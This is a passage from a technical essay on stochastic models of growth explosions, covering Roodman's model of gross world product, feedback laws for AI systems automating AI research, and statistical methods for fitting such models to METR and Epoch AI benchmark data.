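Feller's solution gives the probability distribution of z, and so of y, at any later date for a known starting value. Roodman could therefore estimate the constants by maximum likelihood. For any choice of s, B, δ and σ, the formula gives, for example, the probability density of GWP in 1820 given its value in 1700. Roodman calculated this density for each pair of neighbouring dates, combined the results, and looked for the constants that make the whole series most probable. The method works for gaps of any length, which matters because the first gap in the series is 5,000 years and the last is nine.

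Fitting the solved curve by least squares, as was done in 1960, has the same weakness as a fixed trend line, because a plague in 1350 has no effect on the expected population in 1400. The economist Michael Kremer improved on this in 1993 by using the population at each date to predict growth up to the next. But his method adds an error of fixed size to each growth rate, however long the interval, and two five-year steps of the model are not equivalent to one ten-year step. Roodman compared Kremer's method with maximum likelihood on simulated histories in which the true B was 0.552. The estimates from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for maximum likelihood. The comparison gives maximum likelihood an advantage, because the histories were simulated from the model it assumes.

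The data begin with a GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 dollars) and end with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Roodman tried four versions of the series, with or without three older values going back to a million BCE, and with values for every year or every tenth year after 1950.

| Data | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) | Chance of no explosion after 2019 |
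|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 5 × 10^−139 |
| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 7 × 10^−44 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 4 × 10^−154 |
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 8 × 10^−70 |

He mildly prefers the last version because it leaves out the time before language, when ideas spread differently, and reduces the influence of short-term business cycles. With B at 0.55, each doubling of GWP takes about 68% as long as the one before. The choice of data moves the median date by 32 years, much more than any of the standard errors.

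When Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from 10,000 BCE, actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This apparently good fit doesn't show that GWP closely follows the model. The model's constants came from the same GWP series, and the simulated histories vary so widely that a series could stay near the middle without following the model closely. Of the twenty histories plotted in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have still not exploded by 5000 CE.

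A stricter test is to forecast each value from earlier data alone. If the model is right, the real values should fall evenly across the percentiles of these forecasts, and each value's percentile should be independent of the one before. Instead, GWP was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and all four values since 1990 were low. The preferred fit also fails a formal test for independence (p = 0.007). Nicholas Joseph, who summarised the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, puts the recent values around the 25th percentile and argues that a good model should not keep missing in the same direction.

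### Why shocks change the date but don't prevent the explosion

Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an infinite future possible but not inevitable. The logarithm of GWP shows why it did not. Itô's rule gives

d(ln y) = [(s − σ²/2)·y^B + δ] dt + σ·y^(B/2) dW

The σ²/2 is the same correction that separates the median from the mean in geometric Brownian motion. Here it is multiplied by y^B, as the acceleration is, so random shocks reduce the acceleration by the same fraction at every level of output. If σ²/2 were at least as large as s, the shocks would cancel the acceleration and no path would explode. In the preferred fit, s is 14 times as large as σ²/2, so the shocks would have to be almost four times their estimated size to prevent an explosion.

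The other way the model could avoid an explosion is through δ, which the preferred fit puts slightly below zero. At that value, steady losses outweigh growth only when output is below an estimated $69 million a year, and GWP in 2019 was about a million times larger. A run of bad shocks would have to shrink the world economy to roughly that size to prevent an explosion, and 10^−69 is essentially the model's probability of such a run. If δ were exactly zero, the probability would be zero too. The data hardly determine δ, whose standard error is almost four times the estimate, so the exponent in 10^−69 shows little more than that the probability is very small.

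Shocks do spread the date. If the tiny effect of δ is left out, Feller's solution gives the time to explosion as

T = z(0) / (a·G)

where G is a random number from a gamma distribution with shape 1 − c/a. In the preferred fit, z(0)/a is about 650 years for a start in 2019 and the shape is 23.8. G is therefore usually between 19 and 29. The median T is just under 28 years, which gives 2047, and nine in ten paths explode between about 2039 and 2059. Without any shocks the date would be about 2045.

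That range reflects only process noise. Roodman also gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047, but this measures uncertainty in the median due to the parameters. The standard deviations are similar, at about six years for process noise and eight for parameter uncertainty. Neither range accounts for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

### How much the data can support

The ancient figures are an obvious weakness. Historians of population have often copied and adjusted one another's numbers, and Roodman filled many gaps in income per person by assuming that it rose in proportion to population on a logarithmic scale. He tested the effect of errors by shifting all the values down or up by a published measure of their uncertainty, which is about 100% for 10,000 BCE and 1% for today. The median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. This test does not cover errors that ran in different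 directions in different periods, which could move the date further.

Recent data change the answer more. In another check, Roodman stopped the series at 2000, and the median explosion year was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data, all of them reliable, delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. An alternative series of historical estimates by the economist Brad De Long, also stopped at 2000, gave a median of 2022.

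The predicted date moves later because the world economy is growing more slowly than the equation implies. At the 2019 level of output, the preferred constants imply expected growth of about 7% a year, with a typical yearly shock of 10 percentage points. In Roodman's own data, actual growth was about half as fast and far steadier, staying between 2.9% and 4.3% in every year from 2011 to 2019. With the average growth rate for those years and the same B, the formula for the time left gives an explosion around 2071 instead of 2047. The model's shocks are too large because the convenient power in the equation makes them grow with output in a fixed way. Roodman warns that this may misstate how random economic history has been.

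Steady growth also has a longer record in the richest countries. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman replies that economists have a better explanation for acceleration than for steadiness. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, output doubles, as if there were now two identical economies. If technology also doubles, output quadruples. If the same share of output then goes back into every input, each input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold. The standard model of growth, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model, so its steady growth is assumed.

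US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but growth in income per person did not slow to match. This counts against the economist Charles Jones's proposal that population growth is the real source of steady growth. New ideas are getting harder to find, but in models like Roodman's, total output can still accelerate while each dollar of research buys less progress, because the number of dollars keeps rising. Roodman's estimate of B implies roughly constant returns to research over the very long run.

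These replies show that acceleration is plausible in theory, but they do not explain why it stopped. Joseph points out that an exponential fits the past 70 years quite well, and he is unsure whether the recent trend or the ancient one should guide a forecast. Roodman's formal comparison does not help with that choice, because the exponential model it decisively rejects has a single constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE, which nobody proposes. He did not fit a model of the serious alternative, in which growth accelerated until the twentieth century and then held steady or slowed.

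Alexander (2019), in *1960*, offers a reason for the change. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, more ideas allowed more production, and more production fed more people. Once richer societies began to have fewer children, more production no longer led to more people. Industrial machinery made up for some of the missing workers, but not for the missing researchers. Roodman's fit to world population reflects this slowdown. It gives almost the same B as GWP, 0.56, but a median explosion year of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. He considers GWP the better measure of the world's capacity to innovate. GWP growth has slowed less than population growth, partly because countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones, a source of growth that will shrink as the gap closes.

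The model does worst when fitted to world income per person, where the median history explodes before 6600 BCE. Roodman suggests that a single variable cannot reproduce thousands of years of near-constant living standards followed by a sudden rise. Older data cause a related problem. When fitted to yearly data from a million BCE onwards, the model gives a 98% chance that an economy as small as the earliest one in the data would never explode. The preferred fit, which starts at 10,000 BCE, puts that chance at only about one in six billion.

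Roodman agrees that physical limits rule out infinite output, and he takes the model's prediction of it as a sign that something the model leaves out will start to matter. Inventions take time to spread, for instance, and any delay keeps output finite, though possibly enormous. The supply of energy and natural resources is a harder limit. In one simulation, he added slowly renewing resources that production uses up. Growth took off about a thousand years earlier than without them, but it exhausted the resources, and output fell almost to zero. An accelerating model can thus match a past of rising growth without predicting infinite output. Rohin Shah, in the same newsletter, also expects growth to meet a limit but thinks that limit could be far above today's level.

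The 10^−69 chance of no explosion therefore holds only if the fitted equation is right. If there is a 1% chance that growth follows some other law under which it never explodes, the overall chance of no explosion is at least 1%. Roodman acknowledges that his ranges leave out uncertainty about the model's structure, and he treats the result as a challenge to confident forecasts of steady growth, which is the best way to use it. The history of GWP is good evidence that growth rates can rise a great deal over the long run, but weak evidence for an explosion in any particular decade.

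### What carries over to AI

Roodman's model is fitted only to GWP, so its median of 2047 uses no direct measure of AI. Roodman names AI as the most likely cause if growth accelerates again, but that judgement comes from outside the model. Alexander suggests that AI could let societies turn money directly into researchers, restoring the link between economic output and the number of researchers, which falling birth rates had broken. Whether it does so depends on how much AI speeds up research and how much the additional research improves AI, and the twelve thousand years of GWP data measure neither.

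The estimated B doesn't carry over to AI either, because it depends on how the quantity is measured. If y follows the hyperbolic equation with B = 0.55, then y² follows it with B = 0.275 and goes to infinity on the same date. A time horizon might correspond to any power of an economy's research capacity, or to none. Researchers who apply the equation to AI systems that improve their own software, or who fit hyperbolic curves to AI benchmarks, therefore have to estimate B from AI data.

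## Improvements that arrive at random times

When AI systems do the research that improves AI software, better software means more research. Let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research a given stock of computers can do with it. Economists who study innovation assume that progress depends on research effort E and on how far the software has already come:

dA/dt = constant × E^λ × A^(1−β)

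The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research, so E is proportional to A. The equation then becomes the feedback law

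dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β

This is the hyperbolic equation of Roodman's model with ε in place of B, so A goes to infinity at a finite date if ε is positive. ε is positive exactly when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and many researchers quote r instead of ε.

A is not a time horizon or an ECI score. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that a law of this kind describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He regards such a law as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

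### What the estimates rest on

The values currently used come from GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a working paper by 22 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Its central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give ε = 0.39 and r = 1.39. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* uses these values only for illustration and states that its dates are not forecasts of AI development.

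The warning is justified, since GovAI itself calls the evidence for such a feedback loop preliminary. One estimate of r has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes values at which no explosion occurs. Dong (2026), who covered the working paper for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that historical data from three subfields of AI research give central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9.

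The value of λ is also surprisingly high, because it implies that doubling research effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. In Charles Jones's growth theory, from which the law comes, λ cannot exceed 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Ord keeps this limit. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, ε would be −0.01 and there would be no explosion. If the ratio r stayed at 1.39 instead, β would be 0.72 and ε would be 0.28, and the explosion would still happen, but later.

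The law also assumes that AI does all the research. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. IFP, a US think tank, concludes that the evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation but provides much less information about how much automation would accelerate AI.

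### A sum of shrinking waits

Most work on the feedback law leaves out chance. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives the same condition for an explosion and leaves randomness to future work. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, by Xiaoyu Li, Zheng Gao, Chiwun Yang and Zhizhou Sha, adds randomness by replacing smooth progress with separate improvements.

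In their model, the next improvement arrives at a rate proportional to A^ε, where A is current capability, so better software finds improvements sooner. Each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, where h is 1 for a doubling and 0.01 for a 1% gain.

The wait for each improvement follows an exponential distribution, the standard model for the time between events that happen at a fixed average rate, such as radioactive decays. The standard deviation of the wait equals its average. The distribution is also memoryless, so the chance of an improvement next week doesn't depend on how long the wait has already been.

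Let w be the average wait for the first improvement. Each improvement raises the arrival rate by a factor of (1 + h)^ε, so it multiplies the average of the next wait by

q = (1 + h)^(−ε)

which is less than 1 if ε is positive. The time until A reaches infinity is the sum of all the waits:

T = w × (e₀ + q·e₁ + q²·e₂ + …)

Here e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on are independent random numbers from the exponential distribution with average 1. The average of T is a geometric series, and because the waits are independent their variances form another:

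average = w × (1 + q + q² + …) = w / (1 − q)

variance = w² × (1 + q² + q⁴ + …) = w² / (1 − q²)

Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative spread, √((1 − q)/(1 + q)), which depends only on q.

Suppose that each improvement is a doubling and that the first takes 4.5 months on average, the starting value in GovAI's paper. With ε = 0.39, q is 0.763, so the average waits are 4.5 months, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on, which add up to 19.0 months. The first nine doublings take 17.3 months, and the infinitely many that follow take only 1.7. GovAI's paper added up the same nine averages to estimate how long AI progress would take to become ten times as fast.

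The standard deviation is 7.0 months, or 37% of the average. One path in twenty explodes within 9.7 months, and one in twenty takes longer than 31.9 months. The first wait accounts for 42% of the variance and the first three for 80%. The distribution is skewed towards late dates because one long early wait is enough to delay everything after it, while a very early explosion requires several short waits in a row.

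The smooth equation gives 16.65 months if A would double in 4.5 months at its initial growth rate. But growth speeds up, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the smooth equation also gives 19.0 months. The gap of more than two months comes from how "doubling time" is defined, not from randomness.

The average date is much more sensitive to r. With β at 1.01 and the same first wait, raising r from 1.2 to 1.9 brings the average date forward from 34 months to 10.

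### Why chance does not decide whether there is an explosion

If ε is positive, the average waits shrink by a constant factor and their sum is finite. A random time with a finite average is certain to be finite, so every path explodes. If ε is zero or negative, the waits never get shorter on average, and the sum of infinitely many of them is infinite. This holds for improvements of any size, even if their sizes vary at random. Randomness therefore changes the date of the explosion but not the condition for it, r > 1.

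In Roodman's diffusion, large enough shocks could cancel the acceleration. That can't happen here, because every random event is a gain.

By the same reasoning, physical limits would prevent an explosion if they capped the arrival rate, because the waits would stop shrinking and their sum would be infinite. Li and colleagues therefore treat the explosion as a property of the idealised law.

### Many small improvements or a few large ones

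The size of the improvements determines how predictable the date is. Every row of the table has ε = 0.39 and the same initial average growth rate, so larger improvements also come less often.

| Size of each improvement | Average first wait | Average explosion time | Relative spread | 5% and 95% points | Chance of explosion within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 months | 4% | 15.5 and 17.9 months | about 1 in 10 trillion |
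| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 months | 14% | 13.4 and 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 37% | 9.7 and 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 15 months | 25.2 months | 65% | 6.9 and 57.0 months | 20% |

If each improvement raises capability by 1%, a doubling takes 70 improvements, and the long and short waits between them mostly cancel out. With tenfold improvements, most of the uncertainty is about when the first one arrives. Large improvements make both very early and very late dates more likely. The probabilities in the last column depend on using the same initial growth rate in every row, but the relative spread does not.

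Improvements of unequal size make the date even less predictable. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given average date and current arrival rate, equal sizes produce the smallest relative spread. In one example with unequal sizes, the logarithm of each improvement is exponentially distributed, so most improvements are modest and a few are huge. With the same first wait and average of 19 months, the relative spread is 49%, compared with 37% for equal sizes.

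The size h therefore plays the same role as volatility in a random walk, and it is just as hard to estimate. No published measure of AI progress corresponds to it. The 37% figure also holds only if each doubling is a single discovery. If a doubling is instead the sum of 70 small gains, the time it takes varies far less than an exponentially distributed wait, and the first row of the table applies.

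### The time that remains

After the first doubling, the process is the same as before except that every remaining wait is shorter by the factor q, so the time left has the same distribution as at the start, scaled down to 76% of the length. Because exponential waits are memoryless, this is true at every moment, not just when an improvement arrives.

In the doubling example, the average time left is always 4.22 times the current average doubling time. The 5th percentile is 2.15 doubling times and the 95th is 7.10. When doublings take 4.5 months on average, the average time left is 19 months, and the range between those percentiles is 9.7 to 31.9 months. When they take one month, the average is 4.2 months and the range is 2.1 to 7.1. As doublings get faster, the range gets narrower in months, but its upper end stays 3.3 times its lower end.

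This differs from the usual case, in which a forecaster knows an event's date better as it approaches, because the remaining waits here shrink together and the next one or two always contribute most of the remaining uncertainty. Every month without an improvement makes the expected date a month later. An improvement makes it earlier by the average wait for that improvement, so the first doubling cuts the average time left from 19.0 months to 14.5. Roodman's diffusion has the same property if its constant δ is zero.

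Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare a response and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. It has to start while the doubling time is at least 5.59 months, so that 2.15 doubling times amount to at least twelve months. In the example, doublings already take 4.5 months at the start, so the government should have begun one doubling earlier. If it begins now, its chance of finishing in time is 86%. If it waits until the average time left is twelve months, when doublings take 2.8 months, the chance is about 44%.

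A trigger for action therefore makes more sense as a doubling time than as a calendar date. But these figures assume that the government knows the model's constants and the current average doubling time. In practice it would see only past doublings, and in this example it would need nine of them to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with 95% reliability.

### When ε may be close to zero

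When ε is known, very long waits are rare. In the doubling example, the chance that the explosion takes more than five years is about 1 in 7,000. Such waits are no longer rare when ε is uncertain.

In the smooth equation, the time to explosion is

T = 1 / (ε·g)

where g is the current growth rate, 0.154 a month in the example. T is therefore longer than t whenever ε lies between zero and 1/(g·t). If the forecaster's probability density for ε has some positive value p at zero, the chance of ε falling in that narrow range is about p/(g·t). The chance of waiting longer than t therefore falls only as 1/t, so a wait of more than 20 years is about half as likely as one of more than 10. Li and colleagues prove that random improvements have the same tail, with the same constant.

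The tail thins out so slowly that the expected waiting time is infinite, even though explosion is certain for every positive ε. This happens because values of ε just above zero give enormous waits.

To illustrate, Li and colleagues fitted a bell curve for the logarithm of r to the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the smooth equation gives a median wait of 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The overall chance of no explosion within five years is 37%, which includes the 26% chance that one never happens. Any weakness in the interval also affects these figures, but they show that for long waits, not knowing ε matters far more than the random timing of improvements.

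### Setbacks, clusters and scarce computers

The model allows no setbacks, but real research results sometimes turn out to be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal AI model, and a day later three were withdrawn because of a sign error. Older gains can also lose their value. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that algorithms that suited GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4.

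 A steady loss of this kind would act like the negative δ in Roodman's equation, so it would hardly matter once growth was fast.

It is also doubtful that improvements arrive independently. A breakthrough such as the first reasoning models makes a series of easier gains possible, so improvements probably come in clusters. Clustering would widen the range of dates, as correlated shocks did in the backtest on 53 technologies.

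A more serious omission is computing power, which researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research effort as depending on both labour and computing power, with λ no higher than 1. If the supply of computers is fixed, additional AI researchers must share them. A computer-generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives computing power a weight of about two-thirds in research effort. The remaining one-third weight on labour would cut an r of 1.39 to 0.46, well below the threshold.

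Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expects AI researchers to find ways around the shortage, because better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from outside software, including higher economic output that pays for more research. Its simple simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't change that result as long as tasks are automated fast enough. This dispute is about whether ε is positive, which matters more than the effects of random timing.

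The feedback law also assumes that all AI labour goes into making AI more capable. If developers always diverted half of it to safety or other uses, the explosion would take 2.6 times as long but would still happen. Diverting a share that rises with capability can prevent it. With the central estimates, diverting 47% of the labour when software is ten times as efficient as today, and 85% when it is a thousand times as efficient, would turn the explosion into exponential growth.

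### What a delay does

In the model so far, an improvement speeds up research the moment it arrives. In reality, developers have to build it into a new system, train that system and put it to work. Suppose this takes a fixed time D. Research effort then depends on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding ideas still depends on today's:

dA/dt = constant × A(t)^(1−β) × A(t−D)^λ

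Let B = A^β. The chain rule cancels the factor that depends on today's software and leaves

dB/dt = constant × B(t−D)^r

The right-hand side depends only on the past. For the first D months it is known and finite, so B is still finite at the end of them. The next D months then start from finite values, and the same argument applies to them and to every later period of D months. A therefore never reaches infinity at a finite date, however large r is and however short the delay. Li and colleagues prove that the version with random improvements doesn't explode either.

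A delay removes the infinity from the model, but growth is still very fast. If r is above 1, each period of length D eventually multiplies the logarithm of A by about r. With a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the total number of doublings doubles every 6.4 months, so software that had gone through 20 doublings would go through 20 more in about half a year. The proof requires every gain to pass through the delay, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect at once.

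Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies delayed feedback without random shocks. He borrows an idea from epidemiology, where a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. His reproduction number for AI research is

R = χ·a / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1.

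When a and σ are constant and none of the potential gain is lost in testing and deployment, Burtsev's equation is the same as the delayed feedback law, with a = λ, σ = β and R = r. The central estimates then give an R of 1.39. R would fall below 1 if more than 28% of the potential gain were lost.

Adding researchers or computers speeds up progress in this model but doesn't change R. However many are added, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of R per delay. With R at 1.39 and a delay of six months, the limit is 39% every six months.

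Burtsev also assumes that research gets harder without limit as capability approaches the frontier of the current research paradigm. R then falls towards zero, which ends the runaway until a new paradigm moves the frontier. His scenarios use a delay of six months and invented thresholds for general intelligence and superintelligence. Without feedback, general intelligence arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. The strongest feedback shortens these intervals to 4.5 years and less than six months. With the weakest feedback, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and had no direct estimates of the feedback, so the scenarios compare mechanisms and don't predict dates.

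### How short a generation can get

Ord argues that the outcome depends on the generation time, which is how long the feedback loop takes to get from one improvement to the next that builds on it. For capability to become infinite at a finite date, the generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and capability must grow without bound over those generations.

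Whether capability explodes, becoming infinite by a finite date, depends on both the size of the improvements and the time between them, and neither can make up for the other. If every generation takes six months, capability stays finite at every date, even if each generation multiplies it by far more than the last. If each generation takes half as long as the last, adding the same small amount of capability each time is enough for an explosion. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next.

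The doubling time can shrink towards zero without capability ever becoming infinite. This happens if generations have a fixed length but each brings a larger gain than the last. In Li and colleagues' basic model, capability becomes infinite because the waits between improvements can shrink without limit. In the doubling example, the average wait is 12 days after nine doublings, 15 hours after twenty and one hour after thirty. If each doubling needed a new training run of at least three months, the acceleration would end at the third doubling, whose average wait in the model is 2.6 months.

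Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the tools around it in seconds, but that loop covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and he expects its gains to run out quickly. Better training methods take months to yield gains, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened generation times, continue exponentially at a much faster rate once they could get no shorter, and then level off.

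How much progress happens before the loop stops shrinking is an empirical question that we can't settle from current growth rates. For example, if monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models. He also warns that growth without an explosion could still be dangerous, since research running ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

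## Fitting the models to benchmark data

The earlier examples used a volatility of 1, chosen as a round number, and a drift of 2.8 doublings a year, taken from a line through METR's time horizons. Estimating both from AI data starts with a list of passes and failures on individual tasks. Two statistical steps turn that list into an estimate of the drift. Estimating the volatility takes a third step, because measured horizons change with both real progress and measurement error.

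### From passes and failures to a trend line

METR runs each AI system six times on every task, and a program marks each run as a pass or a failure. Some tasks produce a continuous score, and for these Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at human level. The first step fits a curve to each system's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the system's 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 0.6. A half-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the system succeeds 77% of the time. On an eight-hour task it succeeds 23% of the time. The system's 80% horizon, where the odds of success are four to one, is 24 minutes.

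METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times as much.

The second step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. To get an interval for its slope, Kwa and colleagues made 10,000 artificial data sets by resampling task families, then tasks within them, then runs, and repeated the fit on each. If the chosen tasks are easy for their length, every system's horizon comes out too long. The errors are therefore highly correlated between systems, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

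### Putting systems and tasks on one scale

METR takes a task's length as its difficulty. Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams, instead infers difficulty from who passed and who failed. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, is the ECI's formula with every slope set to 1, so a system of ability C passes a task of difficulty D with probability

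p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

A system passes 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% when it is two units above. It passes 27% of the time when its ability is one unit below, and 12% when it is two units below.

The same formula can link two benchmarks through systems tested on both. Suppose the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and two systems score 73% and 88% on it. Their abilities are 1 and 2. On a newer benchmark they score 12% and 27%, so their abilities are two units and one unit below its difficulty, which must be 3. A third system, tested only on the newer benchmark, scores 73%. Its ability is therefore 4, and a forecaster can compare it with the first two on the old scale.

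Epoch AI builds the ECI by solving many such comparisons at once, with an extra slope for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues started from 1,324 scores of 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of all possible pairs. They kept only systems with scores on at least four benchmarks, because overlapping scores are needed to place systems and benchmarks on a common scale. They then chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, so they fixed the zero point and the unit by hand, using WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

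This fit does not use release dates, so Ho and colleagues did not assume the steady rise they found. The best systems gained 0.55 units of ability a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Based on a line relating ability to METR's time horizons, a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to 2.9 doublings of the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian applied an item response model to METR's tasks. In the model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a person, which family it belongs to, and a random term specific to the task. Their chart of the resulting abilities, on a suitable scale, was almost identical to METR's chart and matched it more closely than their improved horizon estimates did. METR's numbers may therefore measure general ability on these tasks better than they measure task length, which would suit a stochastic model of capability.

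It is less clear whether one ability is enough to describe a model's performance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first factor in a three-factor analysis accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. But several factors predicted scores on a left-out benchmark better than one did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. In a stochastic model with a single ability, variation specific to one benchmark or skill would appear as noise.

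*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI has equal units. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that one more doubling or one more ECI point is always the same amount of improvement. A model with constant drift and volatility needs a scale with equal units. Without one, the model can still describe how the chosen measure moves, but the fitted drift and volatility may change as systems move along the scale.

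### Separating progress from measurement error

A state-space model has one equation for true capability, which nobody observes, and another for the readings:

dX = μ dt + σ dW

Y(k) = X(t(k)) + e(k)

The first is the random walk with drift from before. In the second, Y(k) is the reading taken at time t(k), and e(k) is its error, with standard deviation r. We can estimate σ and r separately from the data because a shock to X affects every later reading, while an error in Y affects only one.

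The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm in engineering and economics, works through the readings in order. At each point it holds an estimate m of true capability and a variance P for that estimate. When the next reading arrives after a gap of d years, the calculation is

predicted capability = m + μd, with variance P + σ²d

surprise v = Y − (m + μd), with variance S = P + σ²d + r²

gain K = (P + σ²d) / S

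new estimate = m + μd + Kv, with variance (1 − K)(P + σ²d)

The gain is the fraction of the surprise treated as signal rather than noise. It is close to 1 when readings are precise and close to 0 when they are mostly noise.

For example, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes in its 1.1 revision, so X is 1.83, and the published interval implies an error variance of 0.27. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 0.30 years later. With a drift of 2.8 and a volatility of 1, the predicted X for that date is 2.67, or 6.4 hours, with a variance of 0.57. METR measured 5.3 hours, which is 0.26 doublings lower, and the error variance of that measurement is 0.29. The gain is 0.57/0.86, or 0.66, so the new estimate is 5.7 hours, about two-thirds of the way from the prediction to the measurement.

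The surprises also give the likelihood of any choice of constants. If the constants are right, each surprise is an independent draw from a bell curve with variance S, so the log-likelihood is

−½ × the sum over all readings of [ln(2πS) + v²/S]

If the volatility is too small, the surprises are bigger than the model predicts, which makes v²/S large. Raising it too far makes ln(2πS) large, because the model spreads its probability over values that never occur. The best estimates of μ and σ maximise the whole expression. In the example, the Opus 4.5 reading is 1.4 times as likely with a volatility of 1 as with a volatility of 2, so this one reading hardly helps to choose between them.

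The filter can also give each reading its own standard deviation r, since the readings differ in quality. METR's first 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 6 to 98 hours, or about four doublings. A 95% interval spans about four standard deviations, so r is about one doubling. After METR corrected its method in March 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours. The narrower interval that Cotra reports still gives an r of 0.93, compared with 0.37 for o3.

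For February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, the filter in this example predicts a horizon of 8.3 hours. The measured horizon was 12 hours, but the reading is noisy and its gain is only 0.31, so the estimate rises to just 9.3 hours. A forecast based on the latest reading alone would start from 12. These figures are illustrative because the two earlier readings predate METR's correction. The filter also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which describes the error in this reading poorly. The interval around the measurement extends 1.2 doublings below it and 2.5 above, so a symmetrical error understates the chance that the true horizon is much longer.

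METR and Epoch AI instead estimate capability without using dates, then fit a trend line to the estimates. Nguyen and Fithian use release dates only to plot their results. None of the three methods estimates volatility.

### Checking the volatility by hand

A rough estimate of volatility takes only subtraction. The change between two readings is the drift over the gap, plus the shocks in between, plus the second error, minus the first. If the errors are independent, the variances add:

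variance of the change = σ²d + 2r²

Progress adds more variance as the gap gets longer, while measurement adds the same amount however short the gap is.

METR published horizons and intervals for seven systems measured on both its old and new task sets. The table uses the new values, subtracts a drift of 2.8 doublings a year from each change, and squares the remainder. The last column gives the sum of the two readings' error variances, which replaces 2r² when the errors differ in size.

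| From one system to the next | Gap (years) | Change (doublings) | Change minus drift | Squared | Expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
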